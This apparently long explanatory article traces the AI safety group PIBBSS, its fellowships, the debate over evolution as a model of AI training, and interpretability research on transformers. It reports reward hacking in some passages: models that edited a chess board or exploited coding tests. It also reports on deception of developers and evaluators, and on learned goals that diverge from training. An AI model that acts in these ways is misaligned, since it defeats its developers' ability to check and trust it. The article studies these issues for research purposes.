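# The PIBBSS bet: learning about AI alignment from biological and social systems

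## The argument for learning from natural intelligence, 2021 to 2022

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), now called Principles of Intelligence, is an AI safety research organisation. Its founders started from a wager, here called the PIBBSS bet, that principles of intelligent behaviour found in brains, ecosystems, markets and institutions also apply to AI systems and can help align them.

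Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue the goals people intend. Researchers worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or beat people at most kinds of mental work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that an AGI trained like today's most capable models could learn to deceive its developers because deception earns a higher reward, and could acquire goals that conflict with human interests.

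Nora Ammann and a colleague who goes by TJ founded PIBBSS in 2021, and Ammann dates her leadership of it from that year in *New Executive Team & Board* (2024). She trained in complex systems, philosophy of science and political philosophy, according to the Foresight Institute's page *Nora Ammann*. This background shows in the founding argument, much of which concerns how people come to know things about machines. In December 2021 the founders announced a summer fellowship, funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, and they ran it from June to August 2022. Sources that give 2022 as the founding date are referring to the fellowship. In *PIBBSS*, an August 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, Ammann described the aim as "knowledge transfer" to AI alignment from the fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature.

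### Studying systems that do not exist yet

Nobody has yet built the AI systems that most worry alignment researchers. Ammann calls this the problem of epistemic access. In a 2023 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, she explained that scientists need a phenomenon at hand to test hypotheses about it, and engineers learn by trying a design, watching it fail and trying another. Neither method works on systems that don't exist yet, and once a very powerful system does exist, trial and error may be too dangerous.

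Ammann sorts alignment research by how it gets around the problem. One approach, which she calls tinkering, is to experiment on current machine-learning systems in the hope that the findings carry over to later ones. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, is an example. Someone who works out how a current language model represents a plan hopes to recognise planning in later models. This only works if the later models resemble the current one in the respects that matter. Prosaic alignment, which is work on aligning systems that extend today's machine-learning methods, is explicitly based on the same assumption.

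Idealisation means reasoning about what a perfectly rational agent would do. People who use it think either that very capable AI will come close to this ideal, or that the ideal is a reasonable first model to correct later. One example is Steve Omohundro's argument about "basic AI drives", which is that an agent with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and to gather resources, since both help it achieve the goal. Much of agent foundations, the theoretical work on what agency, goals and optimisation are, uses this approach. It is hard to test against evidence because there is no ideal agent to study.

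PIBBSS took up a strategy that Ammann calls "intelligence-in-the-wild", which is to study intelligent behaviour where it already occurs, in living and social systems. The researcher Steve Byrnes, for instance, draws on neuroscience to ask how a human brain comes to value things, partly because he thinks the first AGI might be brain-like. Other researchers had already used human evolution as a model of AI training.

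The founders often compared their task to that of a zoologist who studies aliens. In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*, Arik Kershenbaum argues that natural selection constrains an organism's behavior far more tightly than its appearance, so biologists can say something about how aliens would behave but very little about their shape. PIBBSS hoped to gain the same sort of knowledge about AI.

### What the bet assumes

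This approach works only if two assumptions hold. The first is that existing natural systems display intelligent behaviour, so that observing them teaches something about intelligent behaviour in general. The second is that some principles of intelligent behaviour hold across substrates (the materials a system is made of) and across scales, from a cell to an economy. Ammann treats intelligent behaviour as a real phenomenon that can be investigated like any other in nature, and chooses not to start by defining it.

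Ammann claims only that the principles "mostly" hold, and she gives two reasons why that is enough. Researchers can still use whatever does carry over, and where a parallel breaks down, they learn which features of intelligence depend on the material. Here she borrows a distinction from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who separates paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution from marginal ones. A theory can describe the paradigm cases exactly even though real systems differ from them to varying degrees.

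This is reasonable, but it makes the bet hard to lose. If researchers count a match between brains and neural networks as a success and a mismatch as a lesson, they need another way to tell a good comparison from a bad one.

How accurate the comparison needs to be depends partly on its purpose. Accuracy matters least when the comparison is used as a source of hypotheses. Comparing several kinds of learning (evolution, science, machine learning) might prompt somebody to ask whether science as a whole pursues a goal, and then to look for a way to find out. The comparison can be quite wrong and still be useful, because the hypothesis is tested afterwards.

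A comparison can also help people apply what they know about a well-understood system to one they understand badly. Biologists know a good deal about how biological evolution works, and a student of cultural change can use that knowledge to decide what to look for. For this use, the two systems have to be alike, at least in the respects that the knowledge covers.

Engineers can use natural systems as a source of designs and examples of failure. Ammann uses markets as an example. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what people care about once somebody optimises hard for it. Profit is such a measure, yet markets still supply people with things they want. Ammann asks why markets don't fail completely, and whether government policies against monopoly could suggest ways to make machine-learning systems more robust. Her example of failure is a scenario from Scott Alexander in which one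 automated firm builds mining machines out of iron and another uses the machines to mine iron. The firms sell to each other and both grow, but no human benefits.

### Simon's test

Ammann took her criterion for the stricter uses from Herbert Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial*. Simon described any artefact in terms of its inner system (how it is put together) and its outer environment (the conditions in which it has to reach its goal). Many different inner systems can reach the same goal in the same environment, and those that do are functionally equivalent. If an inner system suits its environment well, an observer can predict much of its behaviour from the environment alone.

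Ammann concludes from this that an analogy is usable when it rests on functional equivalence and when the researcher can ignore the inner details, keeping only the organisation of the parts, without losing the behaviour in question. Simon used the example of electricity. Maxwell's equations describe current from a nuclear plant and current from a coal plant equally well, so nobody needs to know which plant produced it, and neither current is an imitation of the other. Ammann holds that intelligent behaviour is a similarly robust abstraction.

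That last step is the weakest in the argument. Physicists can ignore the power station because they have the equations and have checked them, but nobody has equations for intelligent behaviour. Researchers can use Simon's test to identify what they need to establish for each comparison, but the claim that intelligence will generally pass the test just restates the bet.

In her interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann responds to such doubts by proposing to use many analogies at once. She says no single analogy is true, but if several independent ones suggest that a system has some feature, we should be more confident that it does. The argument depends on the analogies being independent. Brains, ant colonies, languages and markets all come from one history of life on Earth, and several of them involve humans, so they may share features for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

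Ammann's model for doing this research well is the biologist Michael Levin's laboratory. Levin defines intelligence, without reference to neurons, as competence at reaching a goal despite changed circumstances and new disturbances. His group applies this definition to the growth of bodies. Cells collectively build an organ, correct for disturbances and arrive at the right anatomy, which Levin describes as a search through a space of possible shapes. The group studies how electrical signals between cells steer this process and applies the idea to synthetic biology, medicine and robots made from living tissue. Ammann admires how the group uses theory, experiment and engineering to check one another. Its work is good evidence that a notion of intelligence without brains can guide laboratory research. However, Levin's successes are with living cells, and PIBBSS needs the approach to carry over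 to trained neural networks.

### A worked case from ecology

The fellowship's organisers published sample projects, including one proposed by the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit that shows how much work it takes to develop a single analogy. Ecologists have long wondered why the tropics have so many species, and some think the answer involves how much energy flows through an ecosystem. The proposal added that energy-rich places such as rainforests have many organisms that get their energy in relatively simple ways, while places where energy is scarce have fewer species, several of them versatile at finding food.

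Alignment researchers were meanwhile debating whether advanced AI would arrive as one general agent or as many specialised services. These pose different safety problems, because a general agent can pursue its own plan and a service that only translates text cannot. If AI followed the ecological pattern, abundant computing power and money would favour specialised services, while scarcity would favour a general agent.

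The proposal itself matched energy with computing power and economic incentives. The other rows below follow from that choice.

| In the ecosystem | In the AI case | Where the match could break |
|---|---|---|
| Energy flowing through a habitat | Available computing power, and what people will pay for AI work | Sunlight arrives whatever the organisms do; spending on AI depends on what AI can do |
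| A species | A type of AI system or service | A species has to breed and evolve; a company can copy a trained model at little cost |
| A narrow or a broad way of finding food | A narrow or a broad range of tasks | One general model can serve many narrow uses and spread its training cost over all of them |
| Rivalry over territory and food | Rivalry among AI systems | It is unclear what the systems compete for, and where |

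Ammann herself pointed to the bottom row. Ecological models usually assume that organisms compete over a space and use up resources. She told The Cognitive Revolution that when language models interact through text, it is hard to say what corresponds to the space or the resources. Even the unit is unclear, because an "AI system" might be a model, one of several copies of it, or one of several characters that a single model plays.

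The project asked whether the pattern also appears in deserts, mountains and seas, whether existing models of energy flow and metabolism can explain how specialised an individual organism is, and whether those models are useful for understanding AI services. Finding the pattern in deserts and seas would show that it does not depend on rainforests, but it could still depend on biology. To pass Simon's test, the result would have to follow from how competitors divide a limited flow, without relying on metabolism. Yet metabolic rate is a central term in the models, and it reflects facts about living tissue, such as how fast chemical reactions run at a given temperature. Someone would have to remove that term and check whether the models still predicted anything.

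Another sample project started from a closer parallel between biology and AI. Evolutionary biologists disagree about why organisms are so robust to mutation. Some think robust designs are so common among possible designs that a blind search tends to find them, while others think selection favours them directly. Training a neural network is also a search through a large space, so the same question arises about whether training will find models that are robust, or that accept correction from their operators. In this case, researchers can run both kinds of search, evolution and training, and compare them.

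### Why a fellowship

Judging either project takes someone who knows both alignment and the relevant science (ecology or evolutionary biology) in detail, and who has time to find where the comparison fails. The founders thought almost nobody fit this description. Alignment researchers were already borrowing from other sciences, but few had the months needed to learn one properly. Byrnes, who taught himself neuroscience, was the exception. Most ecologists and linguists had never heard of alignment and had no career reason to look into it.

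So the founders proposed pairing alignment researchers with fellows who had graduate-level research experience in a relevant science. The researcher would suggest a project and act as mentor, and the fellow would work on it full-time for twelve weeks, on a stipend of $3,000 a month. The arrangement serves two purposes that are easy to confuse. It aims to transfer insight, by using a concept or result from one field to explain or help design something in another. It also brings people into AI safety, since some fellows will stay in the field whatever they end up working on. If a linguist becomes a good interpretability researcher but never uses linguistics again, the field benefits, but this isn't evidence for the PIBBSS bet.

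The founders published a list of ways their approach could fail. The analogies might be shallow, which would make them useless or confusing. It might be impossible to tell a deep analogy from a shallow one without first putting a lot of work into it. Or the two sides might misunderstand each other too often. Their example of how badly a shallow analogy can go was an essay published the same month.

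### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) attacks forecasts that use biological measurements to predict when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, presents the essay as a series of imagined arguments with forecasters. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that a human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by 2010 and concluded that strong AI would arrive around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive on schedule. A later forecaster instead estimated how many operations evolution had used to produce the brain, and got roughly 10 to the power of 43. In 2020 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a report from its researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how large a neural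 network would have to be to match a brain and how much computation it would take to train. The report put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 summary of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten.

Yudkowsky thinks all three make the same mistake. The date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given state of knowledge requires. Forecasters can plot only the first, and biology does not supply the other two. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in entirely different ways. He argues that they also use computation in different ways, and that people overlook this only because they do not know how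 either one does it. They therefore cannot infer how much computing power AGI will need from how much a brain uses.

The forecast has since done better than Yudkowsky allowed. Looking back in 2026, Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that progress came from more computation, much as Cotra assumed, and that the change of paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not happened. Her central date still looks about twenty years too late, mainly because she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was nearer 200%. With updated figures, a later version of the model gives 2030. This partly supports Yudkowsky, since the main error was about the growth of knowledge, which he had said nobody could plot, but correcting it did not require a different method. The result also gives little support to the use of biology, since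 Alexander allows that the biological estimates may have come out near the right value by luck.

Simon's test would reject the 20-watt comparison, as Yudkowsky does, because energy use depends on the inner details that a usable analogy has to ignore. But nothing in the essay rules out a different type of claim, such as one about how competitors divide a resource. The remark about the key and the lock applies more widely. To establish that two systems are functionally equivalent, somebody has to know how both behave, and the problem of epistemic access is that nobody has seen one of them.

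The founders answered that the fellow would know the source field well enough to expose a shallow comparison, the mentor would catch errors about how AGI is likely to work, and their research communities would catch more. To avoid wasting effort on weak ideas, they let alignment researchers choose the projects, and judged each project's promise by whether a researcher would spend a summer mentoring it. They expected that a few good research programmes would make up for many failures. They also said that the fellowship was partly a way to find out how bad miscommunication would be.

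Involving an ecologist is a real safeguard against bad ecology. The other half of the check is much weaker because it relies on a mentor to know the mechanisms of a system that does not exist. A mentor's enthusiasm reflects how attractive an idea is to alignment researchers, who may share the same mistaken picture of AGI. Ammann published her version of Simon's test only in October 2022, after the first fellows had finished. The founders expected most projects to fail, so they would have learned little from a run of failures, and they named no result that would have counted against the bet.

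## The first fellowships and the dispute over evolution as a model, 2022 to 2023

In the summer of 2022, the first 20 fellows worked on projects that 14 mentors had proposed. About five were philosophers, four came from physics and the study of complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and three from biology. The rest were two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. PIBBSS had also invited linguists, sociologists and legal theorists to apply, but the organisers later said they had done poorly at attracting people from the theoretical social sciences. Many fellows knew little about AI risk, so they spent six weeks before the summer in a reading group on it.

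### The organisers' assessment

In a retrospective on the summer, PIBBSS estimated that at least 6 to 10 of the fellows made interesting progress on promising research, and that at least 11 to 15 gained significant exposure to AI risk. The organisers were especially pleased with work on how brains shape their own rewards, on goal-directed behaviour as a dynamical system, and on how well people could resist corruption by future AI systems. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight said the fellowship was an equal or better use of their time, including six who said it was better.

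The organisers were assessing their own programme, and they had no comparison group, such as 20 machine-learning students working with the same mentors. The figures also mix the fellowship's two purposes, which were to bring people into AI alignment and to bring in insights from their fields. Exposure to AI risk is relevant to the first purpose. Research progress could be relevant to the second, but only where it drew on the fellow's own field, and the organisers did not say how often it did.

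Outsiders could not check most of the research. When a reader asked why the retrospective did not link to it, the organisers answered that individual projects were outside its scope and that much of the work was still unpublished. Some fellows were continuing their projects or waiting on academic venues, some wanted to make sure publication was safe, and some had worked mainly to inform their mentor's thinking. One team had posted its work on dynamical systems publicly. When someone asked again under the call for 2023 applications, PIBBSS added that it would not describe projects in detail without the fellows' permission. These are ordinary reasons, and academic publishing is slow, but the organisers themselves named the shortage of communicable results as perhaps the main thing to improve.

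### Results by research area

The retrospective is more informative where it compares areas of research.

| Area | Fellows | Projects | The organisers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | about 5 | 4 | Among the most consistent |
| Complex systems | about 4 | 3 | Among the most consistent |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | about 2 | 2 | Among the most consistent |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | about 5 | 5 | Some successes, but the most difficulty |
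| Ethics of machine learning | 2 | 2 | Worthwhile; no success rate |
| Applied experiments in prosaic alignment | 2 | 2 | Worthwhile; no success rate |

Even in the three best areas, only about half of the projects gained research momentum. The organisers thought these areas did well because the fellows already had the right vocabulary. Decision theorists, information theorists and cognitive scientists already study much the same questions about agency and minds as alignment researchers, so PIBBSS only had to steer them towards the versions relevant to alignment. The organisers conceded that the benefit to safety is mostly indirect. A clearer theory of agency might help people predict how AI systems will behave, or help later work on interpretability, but it does not make any particular system safer.

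The prosaic projects tried to use cognitive science, evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics to understand machine learning, including how systems learn values and how they might deceive. Fellows and mentors had to build new vocabularies for this work. The organisers gave the example of evolutionary theory, where nobody understood well enough which parts of evolution correspond to which parts of deep learning. The projects that did gain momentum were mostly those whose fellows already knew machine learning. Looking back, mentors were also less excited about these projects than about the rest.

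This matters because the PIBBSS bet is about AI systems, and these projects dealt most directly with the systems people are building. A philosopher who makes progress on a philosophical question about agency has not yet applied that work to a neural network. The role of machine-learning knowledge is harder to interpret. Perhaps biology had something to offer and only people fluent in both fields could translate it, much as the founders expected. Or perhaps those fellows succeeded because of their machine-learning skill and would have done as well without the biology. Five projects are too few to tell. The organisers concluded that transfer to prosaic alignment was harder than they had thought but still worth pursuing, with more teaching in machine learning. Overall, they became more confident in the bet, even though the area closest to a direct test of it had done worst.

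### The second cohort

Ammann ran the second fellowship with a colleague, Dusan, from June to September 2023. They accepted 18 fellows and paired most of them with 11 mentors. The fellows had about three more years of research experience on average than the 2022 group, and were typically finishing a doctorate or had already finished one. To get more usable results, the organisers asked each fellow for three written reports, brought everyone to Prague for six weeks, and held a public symposium at the end that drew about 170 visitors.

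They were much happier with the research this time, and thought they had done better at moving people into work on AI risk. They published a list of all 18 fellows' projects, noting that one fellow had submitted no written work. They did not repeat the comparison by area, so it is unclear whether prosaic projects had become easier.

An outsider can see from the list where the ideas came from. Matthew Lutz drew on his research on army ants to ask what groups of language models might do that a single model can't. Nischal Mainali applied geometric methods from neuroscience to language models, and other fellows began projects on social norms and legal liability. But Sammy Martin wrote about the misuse of AI in war, Martín Soto worked on decision theory, and Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier tested language models and criticised a benchmark. Those three projects may well be good safety research, but they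 don't obviously depend on any natural system. By this time the organisers were describing the fellowship in terms of people, as "centrally a talent intervention".

One anonymous fellow reported learning that some regularities of biological neural networks might also exist in artificial ones, but that methods from computational neuroscience do not carry over one-to-one and some may be of no use in interpretability.

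### The argument from evolution

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made an influential comparison between evolution and AI training. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to improve its score on some objective. Hubinger and colleagues used the term mesa-optimizer for a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, and pointed out that this goal need not match the training objective. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors happen to be red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody could tell which until it encountered a door of another color, such as blue.

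Evolution seemed to supply a real case. The argument goes as follows.

1. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes.
2. In humans, it produced brains that pursue other things, such as sweet food and sex, which usually led to surviving children in the conditions where humans evolved.
3. Conditions changed. People invented junk food, an example that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used on the podcast Clearer Thinking, and contraception. Many now choose not to have children.
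4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection, since it also rewards outward performance without specifying what goals should produce it.
5. So a trained network may have goals that fit the objective during training and depart from it later.

Hubinger and colleagues put little weight on the analogy with evolution. In a footnote they called it evocative and "to some extent, an existence proof", but did not expect it to survive "intense scrutiny". If selection has once produced a mind with goals of its own, then it can happen, but one case is not enough to tell how often.

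Other writers wanted to draw a prediction from evolution. Soares used it to argue for a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system suddenly becomes capable across many domains while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. His argument drew on the fact that human abilities had grown enormously in almost no time by the standards of evolution.

### Pope's objection

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope thinks both uses of evolution fail. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) starts from the fact that animals learn throughout their lives but pass on only their genes. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of evolution. Humans then began to keep some of that learning through culture. Pope calculates that even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000, it advances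 about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He thinks this explains the whole jump, because brains had always learned fast and culture let the results accumulate for the first time.

AI developers spend most of their computing power on one large training run and keep the result. They don't start millions of learners from scratch, let each take a billion steps and delete them all before making one small change to the design, so they have no waste like evolution's to eliminate.

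Pope explains people's indifference to genetic fitness in a similar way. Evolution adjusts a genome, the genome builds a brain with certain built-in rewards, and the brain learns its values from those rewards and from experience. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the network directly. Pope also rejects the idea that evolution trained humans in one environment and then deployed them in another, because modern people's brains learn in the modern world from the beginning. He compares ancestral and modern humans to two separate training runs on different data, so he isn't surprised that they behave differently.

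He concludes that if researchers understand why human abilities jumped, and that cause is absent from AI development, human evolution is no guide to how fast AI will progress, not even as an illustration.

### The replies

The essay won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, which prompted several rebuttals. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, argued that Pope had misunderstood how evidence works. Mowshowitz thinks everyone would have found it reassuring about AI if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He concludes that the actual history must be at least slightly worrying.

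Pope answered in a long comment on Mowshowitz's *Response*. Let J be the jump in human abilities and G the hypothesis that optimisation processes have a general tendency to produce such jumps. The strength of the evidence for G is the ratio

P(J given G) / P(J given not-G).

The argument for a sharp left turn works only if the bottom number is close to zero. Pope puts it close to one, because he thinks culture was bound to cause a jump in humans whether or not G is true. The ratio is then about one, so the jump is no evidence for G. He thinks Mowshowitz's imagined history is nearly impossible, and says it would contradict almost all his models of how optimisation works.

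Pope's reasoning is valid, so the dispute depends on whether he has the history right, which is much less certain. Many animals learn by imitating their parents, and beavers leave dams to their young. If passing on more learning was so valuable, it is odd that evolution produced so little of it before humans. Perhaps culture mattered because it started a new kind of search, in which many brains together discovered fire, language and trade. If a species can stumble on something like that, a jump in AI looks more plausible. The animal examples don't refute Pope's account, since a young animal that copies its parent's movements doesn't usually improve on them and pass on the improvement. But nobody understands the origin of human culture well enough to be sure that his premise is true.

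Mowshowitz also noticed that Pope allows for very fast progress by other routes, such as AI systems that do AI research or collect their own training data, which to Mowshowitz look a lot like humans improving how they teach their children. Pope accepts some of the resemblance but thinks it is the wrong thing to measure. He would build a causal model of each process, use the evidence from nature to revise any factors the two models share, and see whether the predictions about AI change. He finds that evidence from evolution hardly changes them but evidence from brains does. A person needs far less training data than OpenAI's GPT-4, so some design must exist that learns from less.

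Pope's position is compatible with the PIBBSS bet, because he rejects one natural model but defends another. His procedure is easier to apply than Simon's test because it specifies what a researcher should build and compare. But it requires a causal model of how future AI will develop, which raises the problem of epistemic access again.

Other critics deny that humans are an example of failure. According to *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, human intelligence enormously increased fitness, so evolution succeeded by its own measure. There are billions of humans, but the original argument was about what people want, and few want to maximise copies of their genes. Good results so far are not enough to show that an AI system will keep its goal when it gains new options.

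### Simon's test and the restatements of 2025 and 2026

To pass Simon's test, the comparison would have to hold for how a selection process shapes the goals of whatever it selects, even if researchers ignored how natural selection and gradient descent work internally. When the two sides restated their positions in 2025, both relied on differences between those internal workings.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI systems are even less likely than evolved creatures to end up with the values people want. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and natural selection can add only a few bits to it per generation. The genome had no room for a complete guide to lying, so the simplest way to make people who looked like good friends was to make some who really were.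 Gradient descent depends less on that shortcut because it can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, and a network can learn to sound friendly without being friendly.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, start from the same difference but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that natural selection controls behaviour crudely because it can act only through the genome, while gradient descent acts on every parameter, so training data should predict behaviour much more closely. They compare training to raising a child in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral. The child will very probably come to think so too. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the child starts with a human brain and human social instincts, and a network doesn't.

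If the internal details can push the prediction in either direction, evolution and gradient descent are not functionally equivalent in the way the prediction requires. Evolution therefore can't be used to predict how likely misaligned goals are. This doesn't affect the existence proof, because it doesn't depend on equivalence.

The LessWrong writer peralice came to a similar view in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), which accepts only the weak claim that a selection process can produce something with different goals. Peralice argues that broad analogies may have been reasonable in 2005, but researchers can now study how trained AI systems behave in unfamiliar situations, and even poor evidence of that kind is better than an analogy. A commenter replied that the underlying argument never depended on evolution. According to the commenter, a good training score doesn't show how a network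 achieves it, so the score is a poor guide to what the network will do elsewhere.

Some of the direct evidence is worrying. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites reasoning models that edited the board when they couldn't beat a chess program, and models that learned to exploit coding tests and then misbehaved in unrelated safety tasks. These cases support the fifth step of the argument without relying on biology, but they don't establish that the models have stable goals of their own.

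### Selection among AI systems

Evolutionary theory may be more useful for studying what happens when people copy the AI agents that do well and discard the rest. Selection then acts on the agents themselves, so no analogy with human evolution is necessary. Brennan and colleagues, who work in law and finance, adapted a model of selection that Brennan and Lo had published in 2011. In their main example, each copy of an agent either completes a task or follows a rule of conduct. The environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%, and only the copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce.

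A single copy does best by always choosing the task. But if every copy does this, the whole population dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. Let q be the share of copies that choose the task, and m the number of offspring of each successful copy. The long-run growth rate is

log m + 0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q),

which is highest when q = 0.8. The best population therefore divides its choices in the same proportions as the rewards, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

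The researchers also model an agent that learns these proportions from experience. If humans supply the rewards, the agent's choices come to match human judgements, but later training that rewards only the task can undo this. The reversal takes longer if the agent has had more experience with humans. The exact 80% result depends on every copy facing the same conditions and on all-or-nothing reproduction. The team's experiments used only small neural networks.

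*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors. Harris replaces the random mutation of DNA with a branching tree of possible designs, because this kind of design is directed. Fitness doesn't necessarily increase in this model, but under further assumptions, including an upper limit on fitness, it concentrates at the highest level the systems can reach. If deceiving human evaluators helps a system reproduce more than its real ability alone would, selection favours both ability and deception.

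Neither model describes gradient descent inside a single network, so neither fixes the fourth step of the original argument. But both show how a concept from biology can apply to AI without a loose comparison. They make assumptions about how AI systems are copied and replaced, which researchers can compare with what developers do.

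## The turn to mathematics and interpretability, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 PIBBSS launched an affiliate programme for researchers who needed longer than a summer. In its call for the first affiliates, PIBBSS offered a full-time salary for six months, with possible extensions to a year or more.

The programme's best-known result came within months. Adam Shai, an experimental neuroscientist who had spent over a decade studying how brains produce intelligent behaviour, led a group that examined transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. The group used computational mechanics, the study of what an observer must store about a process to predict it. Daniel Filan (2024), who interviewed Shai and his collaborator Paul Riechers for episode 36 of the podcast AXRP, calls it a sub-field of physics. Physicists developed it to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

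### Beliefs about a hidden process

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers on the output of hidden Markov processes. Such a process moves randomly between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move, and an observer sees only the symbols.

One simple example emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, called here Zero, One and Random after the symbol that comes next. An observer who knows these rules but not the current state can assign a probability to each state. These three probabilities are the observer's belief.

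Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits the symbol x and moves to state j. If the current belief is the row of numbers η, the belief after seeing x is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The bottom line adds up the numbers in the top line, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. This is Bayes' rule. Suppose the observer starts with equal probabilities and sees a 1.

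| State before | Belief | Chance of emitting a 1 | Product | State after | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | One | 0 |
| One | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | Random | 2/3 |
| Random | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | Zero | 1/3 |

The products add up to 1/2, and dividing each by 1/2 gives the last column. If a second 1 follows, only the Random state can have produced it, so the observer knows the process is now in Zero. If a 0 follows, Zero and One are equally likely.

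Two different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next symbol. After either "10" or "01", the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but after "01" the observer also knows that a 0 and a 1 will follow the random digit. A good predictor therefore has to store more than its guess about the next symbol.

### The fractal test

When a process has three hidden states, every belief about which state it is in corresponds to a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, which emits the letters A, B and C, updating the belief after each letter produces infinitely many points that form a fractal. The group predicted that a transformer trained only to guess the next letter would contain the same pattern in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sequence.

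They trained a small transformer with four layers. At each position in a sequence, it keeps a running list of 64 numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The researchers calculated the correct belief for every input and used ordinary linear regression to look for a map

b ≈ W a + c,

where a is the 64 activations, b is the three probabilities, and W and c are the numbers to fit. The map recovered the fractal closely.

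A flexible enough map might produce a fractal from any data, so the group ran controls. When they fitted the map to only 20% of the data, the fractal still appeared in the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle. The fractal also became sharper as training went on.

A second process emits two random digits, then a third that depends on whether the first two match. It produces 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while differences in next-symbol predictions explained only 31%. So the network had kept information about symbols beyond the next one, although no single layer held all of it.

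The prediction was correct, though it was risky because somebody had built a transformer by hand that solves the second task without representing the beliefs linearly. But the processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while a language model handles more than 50,000 symbols. The researchers had shown that the network contained the beliefs, but had not tested whether it used them to carry out Bayesian updates.

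### From toy processes to a language model

Shai and Riechers founded a research organisation, Simplex, to continue the work. The Astera Institute funds it (Mahalingam, 2025, *Understanding intelligence*). Simplex's July 2025 progress report covers three follow-ups (Simplex, 2025).

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addresses a puzzle about how transformers could compute beliefs at all. Bayesian updating takes one symbol at a time, but attention, the part of a transformer that gathers information from earlier positions, works on all positions in parallel. The paper works out what an observer could believe if it could only add up separate contributions from each earlier position. These beliefs form a different pattern from the full fractal. The activations just after the first attention layer matched the constrained pattern well,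 though not perfectly.

Simplex also trained networks on mixtures of processes, where a good predictor must work out which process is active. In one experiment the mixture was 29 coins with different biases. When the researchers gave the network flips of the fair coin, its predictions at first got worse, as the theory predicts, because an early run of heads looks like evidence of a biased coin. Simplex thinks a language model may settle on a persona from its prompt in a similar way.

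The third follow-up used processes that take infinitely many ordinary hidden states to describe but have a compact description in the mathematics of quantum theory or a generalisation of it. Networks trained on these processes learned the compact description. The networks ran on ordinary computers, so the finding concerns how they represent information, not quantum hardware.

A remaining worry was that beliefs about hidden states could take too many dimensions to represent. If a process has N independent parts with three states each, a belief over all combinations takes 3ᴺ − 1 dimensions, but separate beliefs about each part take only 2N. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five such parts, whose combined output looked like a single stream of 432 symbols. A joint belief would have taken 242 dimensions and separate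 beliefs 10, and the activations settled into about 10. Larger networks with room for all 242 behaved similarly. Even when the parts were not fully separable, the networks first learned the compact representation and later added dimensions to recover the lost accuracy.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, November 2026) extended this to agents that respond to each other. One of the researchers, the complexity scientist Fernando Rosas, was a PIBBSS affiliate in 2024. The researchers found that small transformers held separate beliefs about each of two interacting agents. They then replaced the belief about one agent with the one a different history would have produced. The network's prediction moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the altered belief, so in this case its predictions depended on these beliefs. This kind of editing worked less well for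 some other processes.

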